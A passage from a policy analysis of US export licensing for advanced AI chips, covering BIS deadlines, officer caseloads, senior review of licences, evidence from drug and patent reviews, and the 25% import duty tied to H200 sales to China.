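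BIS does return applications without action, but no one has documented it doing so to improve its figures. In fiscal 2021 it returned 12.3% of applications, or about 5,100, and denied 1.7%, so returns were about seven times as common as denials. Many of these returns were probably correct, because exporters do apply for licences they do not need. In the UK in 2025, 27% of standard applications ended because no licence was needed or because the application was withdrawn or stopped. The return rate alone cannot distinguish correct returns from those made to improve the figures. Better evidence would be how many exporters reapplied within a few weeks and whether returns became more common as deadlines approached.

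An officer can also pause the time limit by asking the exporter a question whose answer does not matter. The American regulations make this possible, but no published evidence shows it happening at BIS. If officers did this regularly, exporters would hear from them often, but the surveys suggest that exporters have trouble getting responses. Only 8% of CSIS's respondents called BIS "very responsive" to inquiries, and 57% of the companies answering a question in Zheng's survey complained of unreliable communication from licensing officers.

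The most dangerous trick is to approve a doubtful application because the deadline is near. This too is only a possibility at BIS. Annual averages cannot reveal it, since an approval rushed through on day 89 affects them the same way as a careful one. A statistician would need the date of every decision to see whether approvals pile up just before a limit. Evidence of how deadlines affect the quality of decisions has to come from other agencies.

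### What deadlines did to drug and patent reviews

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals after the Act were concentrated in the weeks just before the deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

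The drugs approved close to a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. The withdrawal estimate was imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) because very few drugs are ever withdrawn.

FDA staff disputed the findings in a letter to the same journal, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, saying they could not reproduce them with the agency's own data. Carpenter's team corrected its data and stood by its conclusion. The original ratios are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and three other colleagues, again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved just before deadlines had more safety problems afterwards. This supports the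 earlier conclusion, but the two studies are not fully independent because Carpenter worked on both.

Difficult drugs take longer to review, so the FDA is more likely to approve them near the deadline, and they might have caused more safety problems under any timetable. The evidence that deadlines changed the FDA's behaviour (the bunching of approvals) is therefore stronger than the evidence that the change did harm (the safety problems).

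Licensing officers have less to fear from a bad approval than drug reviewers do, which could make them more likely to rush approvals under a deadline. But they also seem to face less pressure to meet deadlines, because the FDA depended on fees that came with its deadlines, whereas BIS appears to exceed 90 days often without losing any money. The current American limit may be too weak to cause much rushing, but a stricter one could.

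Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Procrastination at the Patent Office?*, found that patent examiners, who work to individual deadlines, completed nearly half of their first substantive reports immediately before a deadline. To test whether this was procrastination, they used the Patent Office's practice of letting examiners start working from home on different dates. The rush before deadlines grew as soon as examiners began working away from their supervisors.

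The rushed reports mostly caused delay, because examiners had to fix them in later rounds of review. Frakes and Wasserman attribute nearly a sixth of the yearly growth in the patent backlog to procrastination, so a deadline meant to speed up work can slow it down. The consequences could be worse in chip licensing, because an officer can't correct a poor approval once the chips have shipped. A licensing office that sets its staff monthly or quarterly quotas should expect the same rush at the end of each period. Giving each application its own deadline would at least spread the rush out.

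### What should happen when time runs out

A deadline does not bind officials unless missing it has consequences. The UK's targets are barely binding, since the main consequence of missing them is a table of poor results in a report to Parliament. However, some penalties for missing a deadline do more harm than having no penalty.

Automatic approval is the most dangerous response to a missed deadline. Part of the American system already works this way, because a reviewing department that misses its deadline counts as having no objection. An officer who approves an unchecked file risks some blame later, but if the file passes because nobody acted, nobody has signed it and even that small risk may disappear. A smuggler would also benefit from applying when reviewers are busiest.

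Automatic denial is better for security, but it lets an office refuse honest exporters by doing nothing. Officers would never have to explain these refusals, and the agency could record every application as decided on time.

According to ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews*, the State Department, which licenses arms exports separately from BIS, intends to decide applications within 50 days where practicable, down from its existing target of 60, and to presume approval for qualifying applications that contain no administrative errors. The presumption applies whether or not the deadline has passed. This may work for well-known buyers in allied countries, but it would be a bad rule for chips because a competent front company can submit an application without errors.

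A better response to a missed deadline is to move the case to someone else and require an explanation. The American procedure is supposed to do this, since the executive order sends any application still unresolved after 90 days to the President. Yet exporters report waiting twice that long, so either the clock is stopped for much of that time or BIS is not following the procedure. Passing a late case upwards also achieves little if senior officials are the ones delaying it, so the explanation has to go to someone outside the agency, such as the exporter or a committee of Congress.

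### The least harmful time limit

On this evidence, the best choice is a target for the share of all applications filed in a given period that are decided on time. The time limit should cover the exporter's whole wait, and the agency should also publish the number of open cases by age. When an application passes the limit, the agency should explain the delay and pass the case to a named senior official, but missing the deadline should not itself approve or deny the application. Routine orders from allied countries need a separate target from orders for China, or quick decisions on the easy cases will hide delays on the hard ones.

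The target should apply to the office, not to individual officers. An officer who cannot finish a check in time should be able to extend the deadline by giving a short written reason, but the case should still count as late in the published figures. Careful officers would then not have to choose between refusing a licence and guessing. Counting extended cases as late gives the office a reason not to extend every case. These rules would probably reduce rushed approvals but not end them, because managers would still press for good figures. Nobody has tested all these measures together in a licensing agency.

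Representatives Gregory Meeks and Darrell Issa introduced the BIS Licensing Efficiency Act in April 2026. The bill would require BIS to report its mean and median processing times to Congress every quarter, broken down by country and type of item, along with the numbers of applications approved, denied and returned without action. BIS would also have to report how many applications had been pending for 90 days or more, and why. It would count calendar days from first submission until the exporter hears the decision, so pauses would no longer shorten the reported time. The bill does not specify whether a refiled application keeps its original date, and it does not require BIS to report the share of filed applications decided within 90 days.

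In the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks issues statement on passage of Democratic export control bills*, Meeks said the bill "will require export license applications to be reviewed within 90 days". The text he introduced is weaker, stating that the Commerce Secretary "should" decide within 90 days. The binding requirement comes at 120 days, when the Secretary "shall" tell the exporter where the application stands and why there is no decision. For chip exports, the weaker wording is probably better, because it makes BIS explain a delay without pushing an officer to approve.

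The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 44–0 on 22 April, according to LegiScan's *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026). In June Meeks offered the same text again in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), apparently as an addition to the annual defence bill. That month the committee also passed the Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act, partly in response to growing delays, and two senators introduced it in the Senate, according to Global Sanctions' *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026).

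The House passed its defence bill in July. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that by mid-November the Senate had not taken up its own version, though committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Any bill not enacted by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. Meeks's party takes control of both chambers that day, so he may have a better chance with a new bill than with this one.

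## Setting caseloads and the number of approval levels

A time limit is useful only if officers have enough hours to decide their cases within it. An agency therefore has to work out how many cases one officer can handle and how many people must sign each decision. If it gets either number wrong, honest exporters may wait for months or dangerous orders may go through, depending on whether the agency holds or approves the cases that officers have no time to decide.

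### From hours per case to a caseload

An agency sets a caseload by dividing the hours an officer has for casework in a year by the average hours needed to do a case properly. That average depends on the mix of cases. In this invented example, an officer has 1,300 hours a year for cases after leave, training and meetings, and a new rule then brings in more of the hardest cases.

| Kind of case | Hours each | Share before the rule | Share after the rule |
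|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat order from a known buyer | 3 | 70% | 65% |
| New buyer whose owners need tracing | 12 | 25% | 25% |
| Advanced chips for a country of concern | 60 | 5% | 10% |
| **Average hours per case** | | 8.1 | about 11 |
| **Cases per officer in a year** | | 160 | 119 |

Only one case in twenty has changed type, but the officer can now handle a quarter fewer cases properly. If the agency still expects 160 cases, it is asking for about 1,750 hours of work from an officer who has 1,300.

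An agency also can't plan to fill every hour of its officers' time, because cases arrive unevenly. In the simplest model of a queue, with one officer and random arrivals, the average wait before the officer starts a case is u / (1 − u) times the length of an average case, where u is the share of the officer's time that cases fill. At 80% the wait is four cases long, at 90% it is nine, and at 95% it is nineteen. About 6% more work can therefore double the wait at an office that is already 90% busy. Waits are shorter when several officers share one queue, but they still rise steeply as the officers approach full capacity.

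BIS does not appear to have a current calculation of this kind. GAO's key practices for designing a staffing model include accounting for what staff do, how often they do it and how long it takes, as well as allowing for risk, consulting the people concerned and checking the data. BIS made such an assessment in 2016 to guide five years of budgets, but stopped mentioning it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. In March 2024 BIS produced another assessment and said it had used a staffing model, but did not give GAO the model. Officials said volatile budgets discouraged them from forecasting more than a year ahead. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to write a long-term workforce plan.

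Officers have a reason to overstate the hours a case takes, while managers who want more output have a reason to understate them. Timing a random sample of real files, and having a second officer work through some of them independently, would be more reliable than asking either group for estimates.

### BIS's caseload since 2013

Without figures for hours, the best available measure is the number of applications per post in Export Administration, the part of BIS that handles licensing. The first two rows below use GAO's figures. For 2025, the table uses BIS's count of applications and the staff losses reported in TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprint of an April 2026 Bloomberg News investigation. Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 employees had left.

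| Year | Applications processed | Posts | Applications per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 24,782 | 217 | 114 |
| 2023 (posts in 2024) | 37,943 | 218 | 174 |
| 2025, if BIS replaced none of the leavers | about 30,500 | about 174 | about 175 |
| 2025, if BIS replaced all of them | about 30,500 | 218 | about 140 |

Licensing officers have higher caseloads than the table shows, because Export Administration also writes regulations, classifies goods and works with foreign governments, and 14 of its posts were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024. If half of the posts did licensing, for example, each licensing officer's caseload would be twice the number in the table.

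The rest of the unit's work has changed as well. According to GAO, requests to classify goods fell by a third between 2013 and 2023, while yearly additions to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies, rose from 185 to 465. Export Administration also investigates whether imports threaten national security, which can lead to tariffs. In July 2026, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that BIS had launched more than a dozen such investigations (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). If managers moved staff from licensing to these investigations, the change would not appear in the number of posts.

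The load per post rose by about half from 2013 to 2023. In 2025 it was at most about the same as in 2023, yet the average processing time had risen from 38 days to 62. Most of that increase came in 2024, before the staff departures, so they cannot explain it. Headcount alone may not explain the rest.

A weakness of this inference is that an overloaded office processes fewer applications than it receives. People familiar with the data told Bloomberg that processed licences fell by roughly 25% in 2025, and one said that applications fell by 15%. If BIS had kept pace with new applications in 2024, these percentages imply that it received about 34,600 in 2025, or 4,000 more than it processed. That would be nearly 200 for each remaining employee if BIS replaced nobody. The estimate rests on anonymous sources, but if it is right, staffing may matter more than the table suggests.

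### Pauses, the shutdown and lost expertise

BIS reportedly stopped processing licences in early February 2025 while its new leaders reviewed export policy. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek Massive Increase in China Penalties* (2025) reported that companies were frustrated that BIS had not publicly acknowledged the pause. The publication's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) reported that BIS was processing some licences again by early March, but that several industry lawyers believed it was still holding sensitive ones, such as those for advanced technology going to China. Bloomberg reviewed photographs of a licensing officer's operating procedures that indicated a pause was in effect in March.

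The 43-day government shutdown at the end of the year added to delays, but probably too little to explain the long waits that exporters report. Suppose that applications arrive evenly and normally take 50 days, and that the shutdown stopped all reviews. About one in seven of the year's applications would have been open when it began, and each would have waited 43 days longer. About one in eight would have arrived during it and waited around 21 days longer on average. Together, these delays would add 8 or 9 days to the year's average wait. The true effect was probably smaller, since BIS says only that the shutdown slowed reviews.

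By the same method, a complete two-month pause would have added about 13 days, but BIS's average rose by only 2 days from 2024 to 2025. The pause may have covered only some applications, or BIS may have become faster at the others. Many held applications may also have still been open at the end of the year, and so not yet included in the average.

Bloomberg's source for the 15% fall in applications offered that fall and the shutdown as an explanation for the lower number of processed licences. The two could account for the drop, since the shutdown took up 12% of the year, and 15% fewer applications combined with 12% less time gives a fall of 25%. But that holds only if BIS did no licensing during the shutdown and caught up on none of the missed work before the year ended.

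The loss of expertise is harder to measure. Some of Bloomberg's sources said at least 15 licensing officers have left, as has the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Ten of the 12 most senior jobs in Export Administration have changed hands since the start of 2025. At least 13 senior officials left or were forced out, including nine who had worked at BIS for a decade or more. The person familiar with the bureau's operations said many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked.

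Even if that is true, the staff who left took knowledge with them. If only five people in an office of 200 can assess an advanced chip order and two of them leave, headcount falls by 1% but the capacity to handle those orders falls by 40%. Exporters' complaints fit this pattern. Respondents to the CSIS survey described long waits before BIS assigned an officer to their application and a shortage of staff who understood semiconductors. The survey doesn't show how much of this came from losing staff and how much from greater demand for the same specialists.

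### Review by the under secretary

The most disputed explanation is that too many decisions go to the most senior officials. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler, the under secretary, had insisted since 2025 on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. His predecessors rarely took part in individual applications, and the regulations give the under secretary a defined role only in appeals. Kessler reportedly has a computer system to speed up his checks and block any licence. Some of the same people said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded the final say as well.

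In *Management Matters*, a CSIS column on how BIS is run, former BIS head William Reinsch makes the stronger claim that all applications must go to the under secretary and that this has caused the backlog. He supports this claim with CSIS's survey, which shows long waits but cannot establish their cause. He knows the agency well, but he openly criticizes its current leadership.

One official cannot read every file with care. At 30,500 applications a year, BIS decides about 120 each working day, and an official who spent five minutes on each would need ten hours. Kessler must therefore pass most of them almost unread, leave many to wait, or look at only some. A quick look adds little delay if he clears the list daily, but any file that needs his approval waits when he is traveling or dealing with a crisis.

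When licences wait for one person's approval, exporters who can reach that person also have an advantage. According to Bloomberg's sources, Kessler told companies that complained about delays to call him to get a licence approved. Reinsch writes that the one reliable way to get action is for a senior company official to meet the under secretary in person. If these accounts are right, a large chipmaker can get its order considered before a less risky order from a small exporter.

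Commerce Department spokespeople declined to comment to Bloomberg. The unnamed person familiar with the operations of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the administration had taken more control of the agency's work, but that this had not caused a licence backlog. The person also called the accounts of Lutnick's involvement false. BIS says in its annual report that it processed licences "expeditiously" in 2025.

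The White House defends closer control as a correction to earlier practice. Its spokesman told Bloomberg that officials had previously been "rubberstamping" decisions with serious security consequences, and Kessler made the same argument to Congress. According to BIS's annual report, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, mostly SMIC and Huawei, while BIS granted only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. Leaders who believe that staff have been approving dangerous exports have a good reason to review individual files, because wrongful approvals are seldom discovered unless someone looks for them.

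The numbers show a change of policy, but not how many of the 2,100 licences were mistakes. They also do not justify senior review of routine orders. Over four years, 2,100 licences is about two per working day, so a written rule sending every Entity List application to the under secretary would have covered them without affecting the other hundred or so files each day. Central control does not always lead to refusals either. BIS approved the disputed chip sales to Alibaba and Tencent while such control was reportedly in place.

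Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, wrote to BIS on 29 July 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She asked whether Kessler was personally reviewing applications and in what circumstances, whether reduced staffing had lengthened licensing times, and how many applications BIS had received and how many it had processed. She requested answers by 12 August, but it is unclear whether BIS replied. The count of applications received would show whether the estimate of a growing backlog is right.

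### What another signature adds

A licence already needs more than one signature. The U.S. House of Representatives bill on licensing efficiency would require BIS to report how many applications pass each of three separate stages: sign-off by a licensing officer, countersignature and validation. Review by the under secretary adds another stage.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares organisations where one approval is enough with those where every level must approve. Requiring more approvals reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful refusals. Suppose each reviewer passes 90% of sound applications and 40% of dangerous ones. If three independent reviewers must all approve, only 6% of the dangerous applications get through, but 27% of the sound ones are refused.

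That large gain in security depends on the reviewers working independently. A senior official who reads only the licensing officer's one-page summary will miss whatever the officer missed. The officer may also take less care because others would share the blame for a mistake. In the earlier example, avoiding possible blame made a further check worth $12 to the officer. If three people share the blame equally, the check is worth $4. An extra level can therefore make the first review worse while adding only a cursory second one.

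A second signature is most useful when the second official checks something the first did not. For instance, a chip engineer could check whether the buyer needs that many processors, while an analyst checks who owns the buyer. If both check the same form for completeness, the exporter waits longer and the agency learns almost nothing from the second review.

### How patent examiners and food inspectors respond to pressure

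The US Patent Office already allots examiners a set number of hours for each application, based on the technology and the examiner's grade. The average is about 19 hours. Each promotion typically cuts the time allowed by 10% to 15%, so the most senior examiners get about half as long as beginners.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners through these promotions. After a promotion, examiners searched less thoroughly for earlier inventions and granted more patents. The additional patents appeared to be of below-average quality. They estimated that giving all examiners as much time per application as beginners get would cut the share of applications granted by roughly a fifth.

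Frakes and Wasserman's study is good evidence that desk reviewers let more through when they have less time for each case. Promoted examiners are also more experienced, which could make them quicker to recognise a good application, but the study controlled for years of experience, and the extra patents were of poorer quality, which suggests that better judgement doesn't explain them. The most senior examiners can sign off their own work, but grant rates also rose at earlier promotions.

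Schedules can affect how strict people are even within one day. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, studied about 12,000 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, one Illinois county and one New Jersey county. Inspectors cited nearly 4% fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day, and about 5% fewer when a visit was likely to keep them past their usual finishing time.

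Ibanez and Toffel controlled for differences between inspectors and between the places they inspected, so the likeliest reasons are tiredness and the wish to go home. The effects are modest, and licensing officers can usually put a file aside until morning. The study's most useful lesson for a licensing office is that an officer should not have to start the riskiest file at the end of a long day.

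### What happens to a case when time runs short

Time pressure weakened checks in both studies, but at BIS its visible result has been a longer queue, mainly because the default is different. American law entitles an inventor to a patent unless the examiner finds a ground for refusing it, and a restaurant stays open unless the inspector records something serious. When examiners and inspectors have less time to look for problems, more problems get through. An exporter who needs a licence cannot ship without one, so an application waits until an officer has time for it.

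Output targets add to the difference. Patent examiners have to finish a set amount of work in each period, so they can't let every difficult case wait, as BIS officers apparently can.

A chip application is subject to both defaults. If BIS doesn't act, the application waits, but if Defense, Energy or State misses its 30-day deadline, that department is treated as having no objection. If only BIS hired more officers, it could therefore end up sending applications faster to departments that lack the time to read them. GAO found that those departments already lose time searching for information. BIS writes reports on whether foreign buyers are reliable, but it stores them on a classified website that only a few of the departments' staff can use, and Energy officials said they did not always know a report existed. Putting each report in the same system as the application would save reviewers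 time without requiring new hires.

Overwork at BIS may also make reviews less careful, but BIS has published no back-checks that would show whether it does. The default is more dangerous in AI auditing if the developer can launch its model on the planned date unless the auditor objects.

### Choosing between the remedies

The administration has put its money into enforcement rather than more licensing officers, which would be the obvious remedy. Its budget request for fiscal 2027 would increase enforcement posts from 299 to 669. Kessler told Congress that enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle, but he made no such claim about licensing officers. The request includes 38 posts for engineers and technical experts in Export Administration, who would support enforcement. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, a commentary for exporters, points out that the request does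 not mention the licence backlog. More investigators may also create work for the same few chip specialists, because enforcement cases need technical assessments too.

BIS could limit senior approvals immediately and at almost no cost by sending the under secretary only applications that meet written criteria, such as a buyer on the Entity List, a very large chip order for a country of concern, or a dispute between departments. If 5% of applications qualified, that would be about six a day, or two hours' work at 20 minutes each. The under secretary could still choose to review any other case within, say, two working days, after which the career staff's decision would stand. Unlike with automatic approval, an officer would have reviewed every application before it was approved.

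The limit should not be a fixed quota, because once the quota was full, officers would have to delay a dangerous case or decide it at too low a level. If too many applications qualify for higher-level review, BIS should change the criteria openly.

Delegating routine cases to career staff, as CSIS recommends, works well with such a limit and mainly saves managers' time. In the invented case mix before the new rule, routine orders were 70% of applications but took 26% of officers' hours, while the hardest 5% took 37%. Halving the time spent on routine orders would free only 13% of officers' hours. Smugglers try to look routine, so BIS should decide which cases to delegate using facts it has verified about the buyer, such as whether inspectors found earlier shipments where they were supposed to be.

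Specialist teams should save more time and catch more problems on the hardest cases. The House bill would move BIS toward such teams by requiring officers with relevant expertise to play "an essential role" in reviewing all applications. But a small team can lose much of its capacity when one person leaves, and its members deal repeatedly with the same few chipmakers. BIS would need at least two people able to handle each type of chip, and others in training to replace them.

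Weighting hours by risk makes it possible to check whether these measures are working. Each officer would get a budget of hours instead of a number of files, and difficult cases would use more of it. The patent study shows the danger of setting the hours too low. Officers could also get more time by labeling easy cases as difficult, so the weight should depend on fixed facts such as the destination, the type of chip and whether the buyer is new. Weighting adds no staff, but it would give Congress a better reason than a count of applications does to fund more of them.

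A reserve of staff helps with sudden increases in work. After the 35-day shutdown of 2018–19, BIS's staff could do no better for exporters than take applications in the order received, according to *Patience tried by export license backlog*, a FreightWaves commentary from the time. That is fair, but it leaves urgent orders waiting behind trivial ones. In 2022 Congress gave BIS extra money for work related to Ukraine, and BIS used some of it to create 57 temporary posts. It later moved 56 of the temporary staff into vacant permanent posts, including 30 in Export Administration. This filled the vacancies sensibly but left almost nobody in reserve.

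BIS can foresee some of these increases because it writes the rules that cause them. The chip rule of November 2026, for example, also controls some remote use of foreign data centres, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Before issuing such a rule, BIS could estimate how many applications it will bring, multiply that number by the hours each should take, and train former officers or staff from other units to handle the routine ones. The specialists could then work on the new chip cases, which temporary officers are least able to judge.

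## Separating licence decisions from the money they bring in

BIS could hire more officers if exporters paid for their applications, but the Export Control Reform Act forbids any fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. Since August 2025, however, the US government has sought a share of the revenue from AI chip sales to China that BIS licenses, which could bring in far more than application fees would.

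Money can influence a licence decision when it reaches the officer through a bonus or promotion, the office as income it can spend, or the government as a whole through tax. The chip charges go only to the government as a whole, but the sums are large, and the politicians who want the money also choose the head of BIS.

### Rewarding the officer

There is no evidence that BIS pays its officers according to the value of what they license. The best guide to what would happen if it did is an experiment with property tax staff in Punjab, Pakistan. Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2016), in *Tax Farming Redux*, randomly assigned 482 local tax units to one of three bonus schemes or to no bonus. One scheme paid staff a share of what they collected above a historical benchmark. Another adjusted that share for the accuracy of assessments and taxpayers' satisfaction, and the third left more to the tax department's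 judgement.

After two years, units with any bonus collected about 10% more revenue than units without one. Units with the pure revenue bonus collected about 14% more, and they did not do much worse on accuracy and satisfaction than units whose bonuses depended on those measures.

The extra revenue came from a few properties that collectors had begun to tax at their true value. Most owners in the bonus areas paid no more tax than before, but they reported higher bribes. Khan, Khwaja and Olken argue that some collectors had been undertaxing owners in return for bribes. The bonus made honest collection worth more to these collectors, so owners who wanted to stay undertaxed had to offer larger bribes.

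Nothing published suggests that BIS has a similar bribery problem for a bonus to worsen. But a bonus could lead to wrongful approvals even without bribes, because an exporter and an officer whose pay rose with the value of licences would both want approval. Property tax is less exposed to this problem because owners want to pay less, while a collector whose pay rises with revenue wants them to pay more. A satisfaction survey like Punjab's would not detect wrongful approvals, because the exporters who received them would be satisfied.

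### Letting the office keep the money

An office funded by fees has a weaker version of the same incentive. The State Department's arms-export office charges exporters a yearly registration fee and keeps the money. Since January 2025, its busiest exporters have paid an extra $1,100 for each approval beyond the fifth, so its income rises slightly with each of those approvals. If Congress lifted the ban on fees at BIS, the agency could avoid this incentive by charging a flat fee on submission, regardless of the outcome. BIS would still gain from receiving more applications, but not from approving them.

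The Minerals Management Service, once part of the US Interior Department, had a more serious conflict. From 1982 it leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties and other payments, and enforced the safety rules for drilling. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started an enormous oil spill. Within a month, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency split into separate bodies for revenue, leasing and safety.

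The presidential commission on the spill concluded in *Deep Water* (2011) that the agency had a built-in incentive to promote drilling, which conflicted with its duty to make drilling safe. Former directors told the commission that royalty issues had taken up most of their time. The agency passed most of the money on to the Treasury and other recipients, so the conflict probably affected the agency less through its own budget than through what its directors focused on and what politicians expected of them. The commission also blamed a shortage of skilled inspectors and the industry's resistance to regulation, and a single disaster isn't enough evidence to determine how much each cause contributed.

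Chip exports already have some of the separation that the oil agency lacked, because the customs service, which is in a different department, collects the 25% charge. But the Commerce Secretary oversees BIS, can exempt further uses of chips from the charge, and advises the president on whether to change it. The oil agency's three successors likewise all answer to the Interior Secretary. Splitting an agency protects inspectors from pressure by a director responsible for raising revenue, but a secretary or president with that responsibility can still pressure them.

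### From a 15% share to a 25% duty

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from sales to China of two weaker chips, the H20 and the MI308. President Trump said he had first asked Nvidia for 20%. In its quarterly report that month, Nvidia said officials expected 15% or more, but the government had not published a regulation requiring it.

The amounts at stake turned out to be small. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20 chips in its next quarter, and 15% of that would be $7.5 million. AMD sold about $390 million of MI308 chips to China in the last quarter of 2025, and 15% of that would be about $59 million. It is unclear whether either company paid.

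The government found a legal mechanism for charging a fee on sales of the more powerful H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a law-firm note on JD Supra. Five weeks later, he imposed the charge through a proclamation, the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). Its main text mentions neither China nor export licences. It puts a 25% duty on certain advanced chips when they *enter* the United States, but exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups, repairs, public bodies and several other domestic uses. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that the duty therefore falls on chips that are not intended for use in the United States.

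TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so chips bound for China would not normally pass through the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, the same day as the duty, gives exporters a reason to send them that way. It offers case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States, and keeps the presumption of denial for chips shipped from elsewhere. It also requires a laboratory to test every shipment inside US customs territory. That wording probably rules out testing in a foreign-trade zone, where importers can hold goods without paying duty. Exporters cannot reclaim the duty when they send the chips abroad, because the proclamation excludes the refund that importers can often claim on re-exported goods.

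The exemptions cover almost everyone else. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that importers paid little or no duty on processing units worth $143.2 billion that entered the US in the first half of 2026. At 25%, they would have owed about $36 billion.

The duty's revenue is harder to estimate. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. A 25% duty on that amount would be $600 million, but the duty depends on the value declared at import, and Nvidia did not say how much of the total came from the H200. About 600,000 H200 chips were also waiting in Hong Kong for China's permission to enter the mainland. The sales figure can't include most of them, since $2.4 billion spread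 over 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each. If they passed through the United States for testing, the duty applied to them whether or not China lets them in.

Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason. The arrangement appears to remain in place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia has reinstated as chief executive, told lawmakers on 1 December that he still opposes a complete ban.

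### What the rule checks, and who picks the laboratory

The January rule requires the exporter to certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order. The total computing power of the chips it sends to China may not exceed half the total for chips of the same model that it has shipped to American customers. The exporter must also confirm that the buyer is not a military user, describe how the buyer will secure the chips and screen its customers, and name any intended remote users from China and seven other places. BIS expected the rule to add about 100 applications a year.

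The exporter also picks the testing laboratory and gives BIS its name and address. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, own no stake in any party to the sale and gain nothing from the export beyond its testing fee. It can test a sample that it selects from each batch. BIS may disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it names another.

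Letting the exporter choose its tester creates the same conflict of interest as letting an AI developer choose its auditor. The danger is smaller because the laboratory measures physical properties such as memory bandwidth, and a second laboratory could repeat the measurement the next day. BIS could afford to have the measurements repeated for a random sample of shipments.

The tests cannot show where the chips go afterwards. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told Congress that he was not aware of Nvidia checking on any H200 after it reached China, according to a statement by Representative Gregory Meeks quoted in The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*. The government thus collects precise figures for each shipment's value and speed, while the exporter apparently has none for diversion, an imbalance that distorts incentives in the multitask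 model.

### Arguments about the charge

Most of the public argument is about the sales rather than the charge. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, Kessler said controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Huang argues that a ban would push China to build up its own chipmakers. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, replies that China will develop its own chips anyway and that American chips only help it in the meantime (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026).

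There is also a reasonable case for the charge. A licence to sell in a closed market is valuable, and the public could fairly claim part of that value. If Nvidia passes the charge on to Chinese companies, they will probably buy somewhat fewer chips. Bringing the chips through the United States also gives officials a chance to inspect them, though BIS could require that route without the charge.

The main objection is that a payment doesn't make a dangerous sale any safer. A charge could compensate the public for risk if it rose with the risk, but this one is 25% whether the buyer is a car maker or a company with ties to the Chinese military. Every refusal also has a known cost in lost revenue, while the harm it may have prevented has no figure. If BIS turns down an order worth $1 billion, the Treasury loses $250 million, which is more than BIS's whole appropriation for fiscal 2024 (roughly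 $190 million on GAO's figures).

The table shows how quickly the money from licences can exceed the agency's budget. The last two rows use a hypothetical price of $20,000 per chip and chip numbers that the Associated Press took from congressional records.

| Sales to China | Value | 25% charge | Multiple of BIS's appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A round example | $1 billion | $250 million | 1.3 |
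| Nvidia's licensed sales, August to October 2026 | $2.4 billion | $600 million | 3 |
| All 879,868 chips approved by May 2026 | $17.6 billion | $4.4 billion | 23 |
| All 3.4 million chips requested | $68 billion | $17 billion | 89 |

The charge must also comply with the ban on licence application fees and the Constitution's rule that Congress may not tax goods exported from any state. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because its amount depended on the value of the cargo, not on the services the exporter used. A plain 25% share of export revenue would have the same defect.

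Meeks said that Teter warned Nvidia it could not legally hand over its profits, and that the administration then devised the import duty. Meeks also said that Trump had first demanded 50% of the profits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*.

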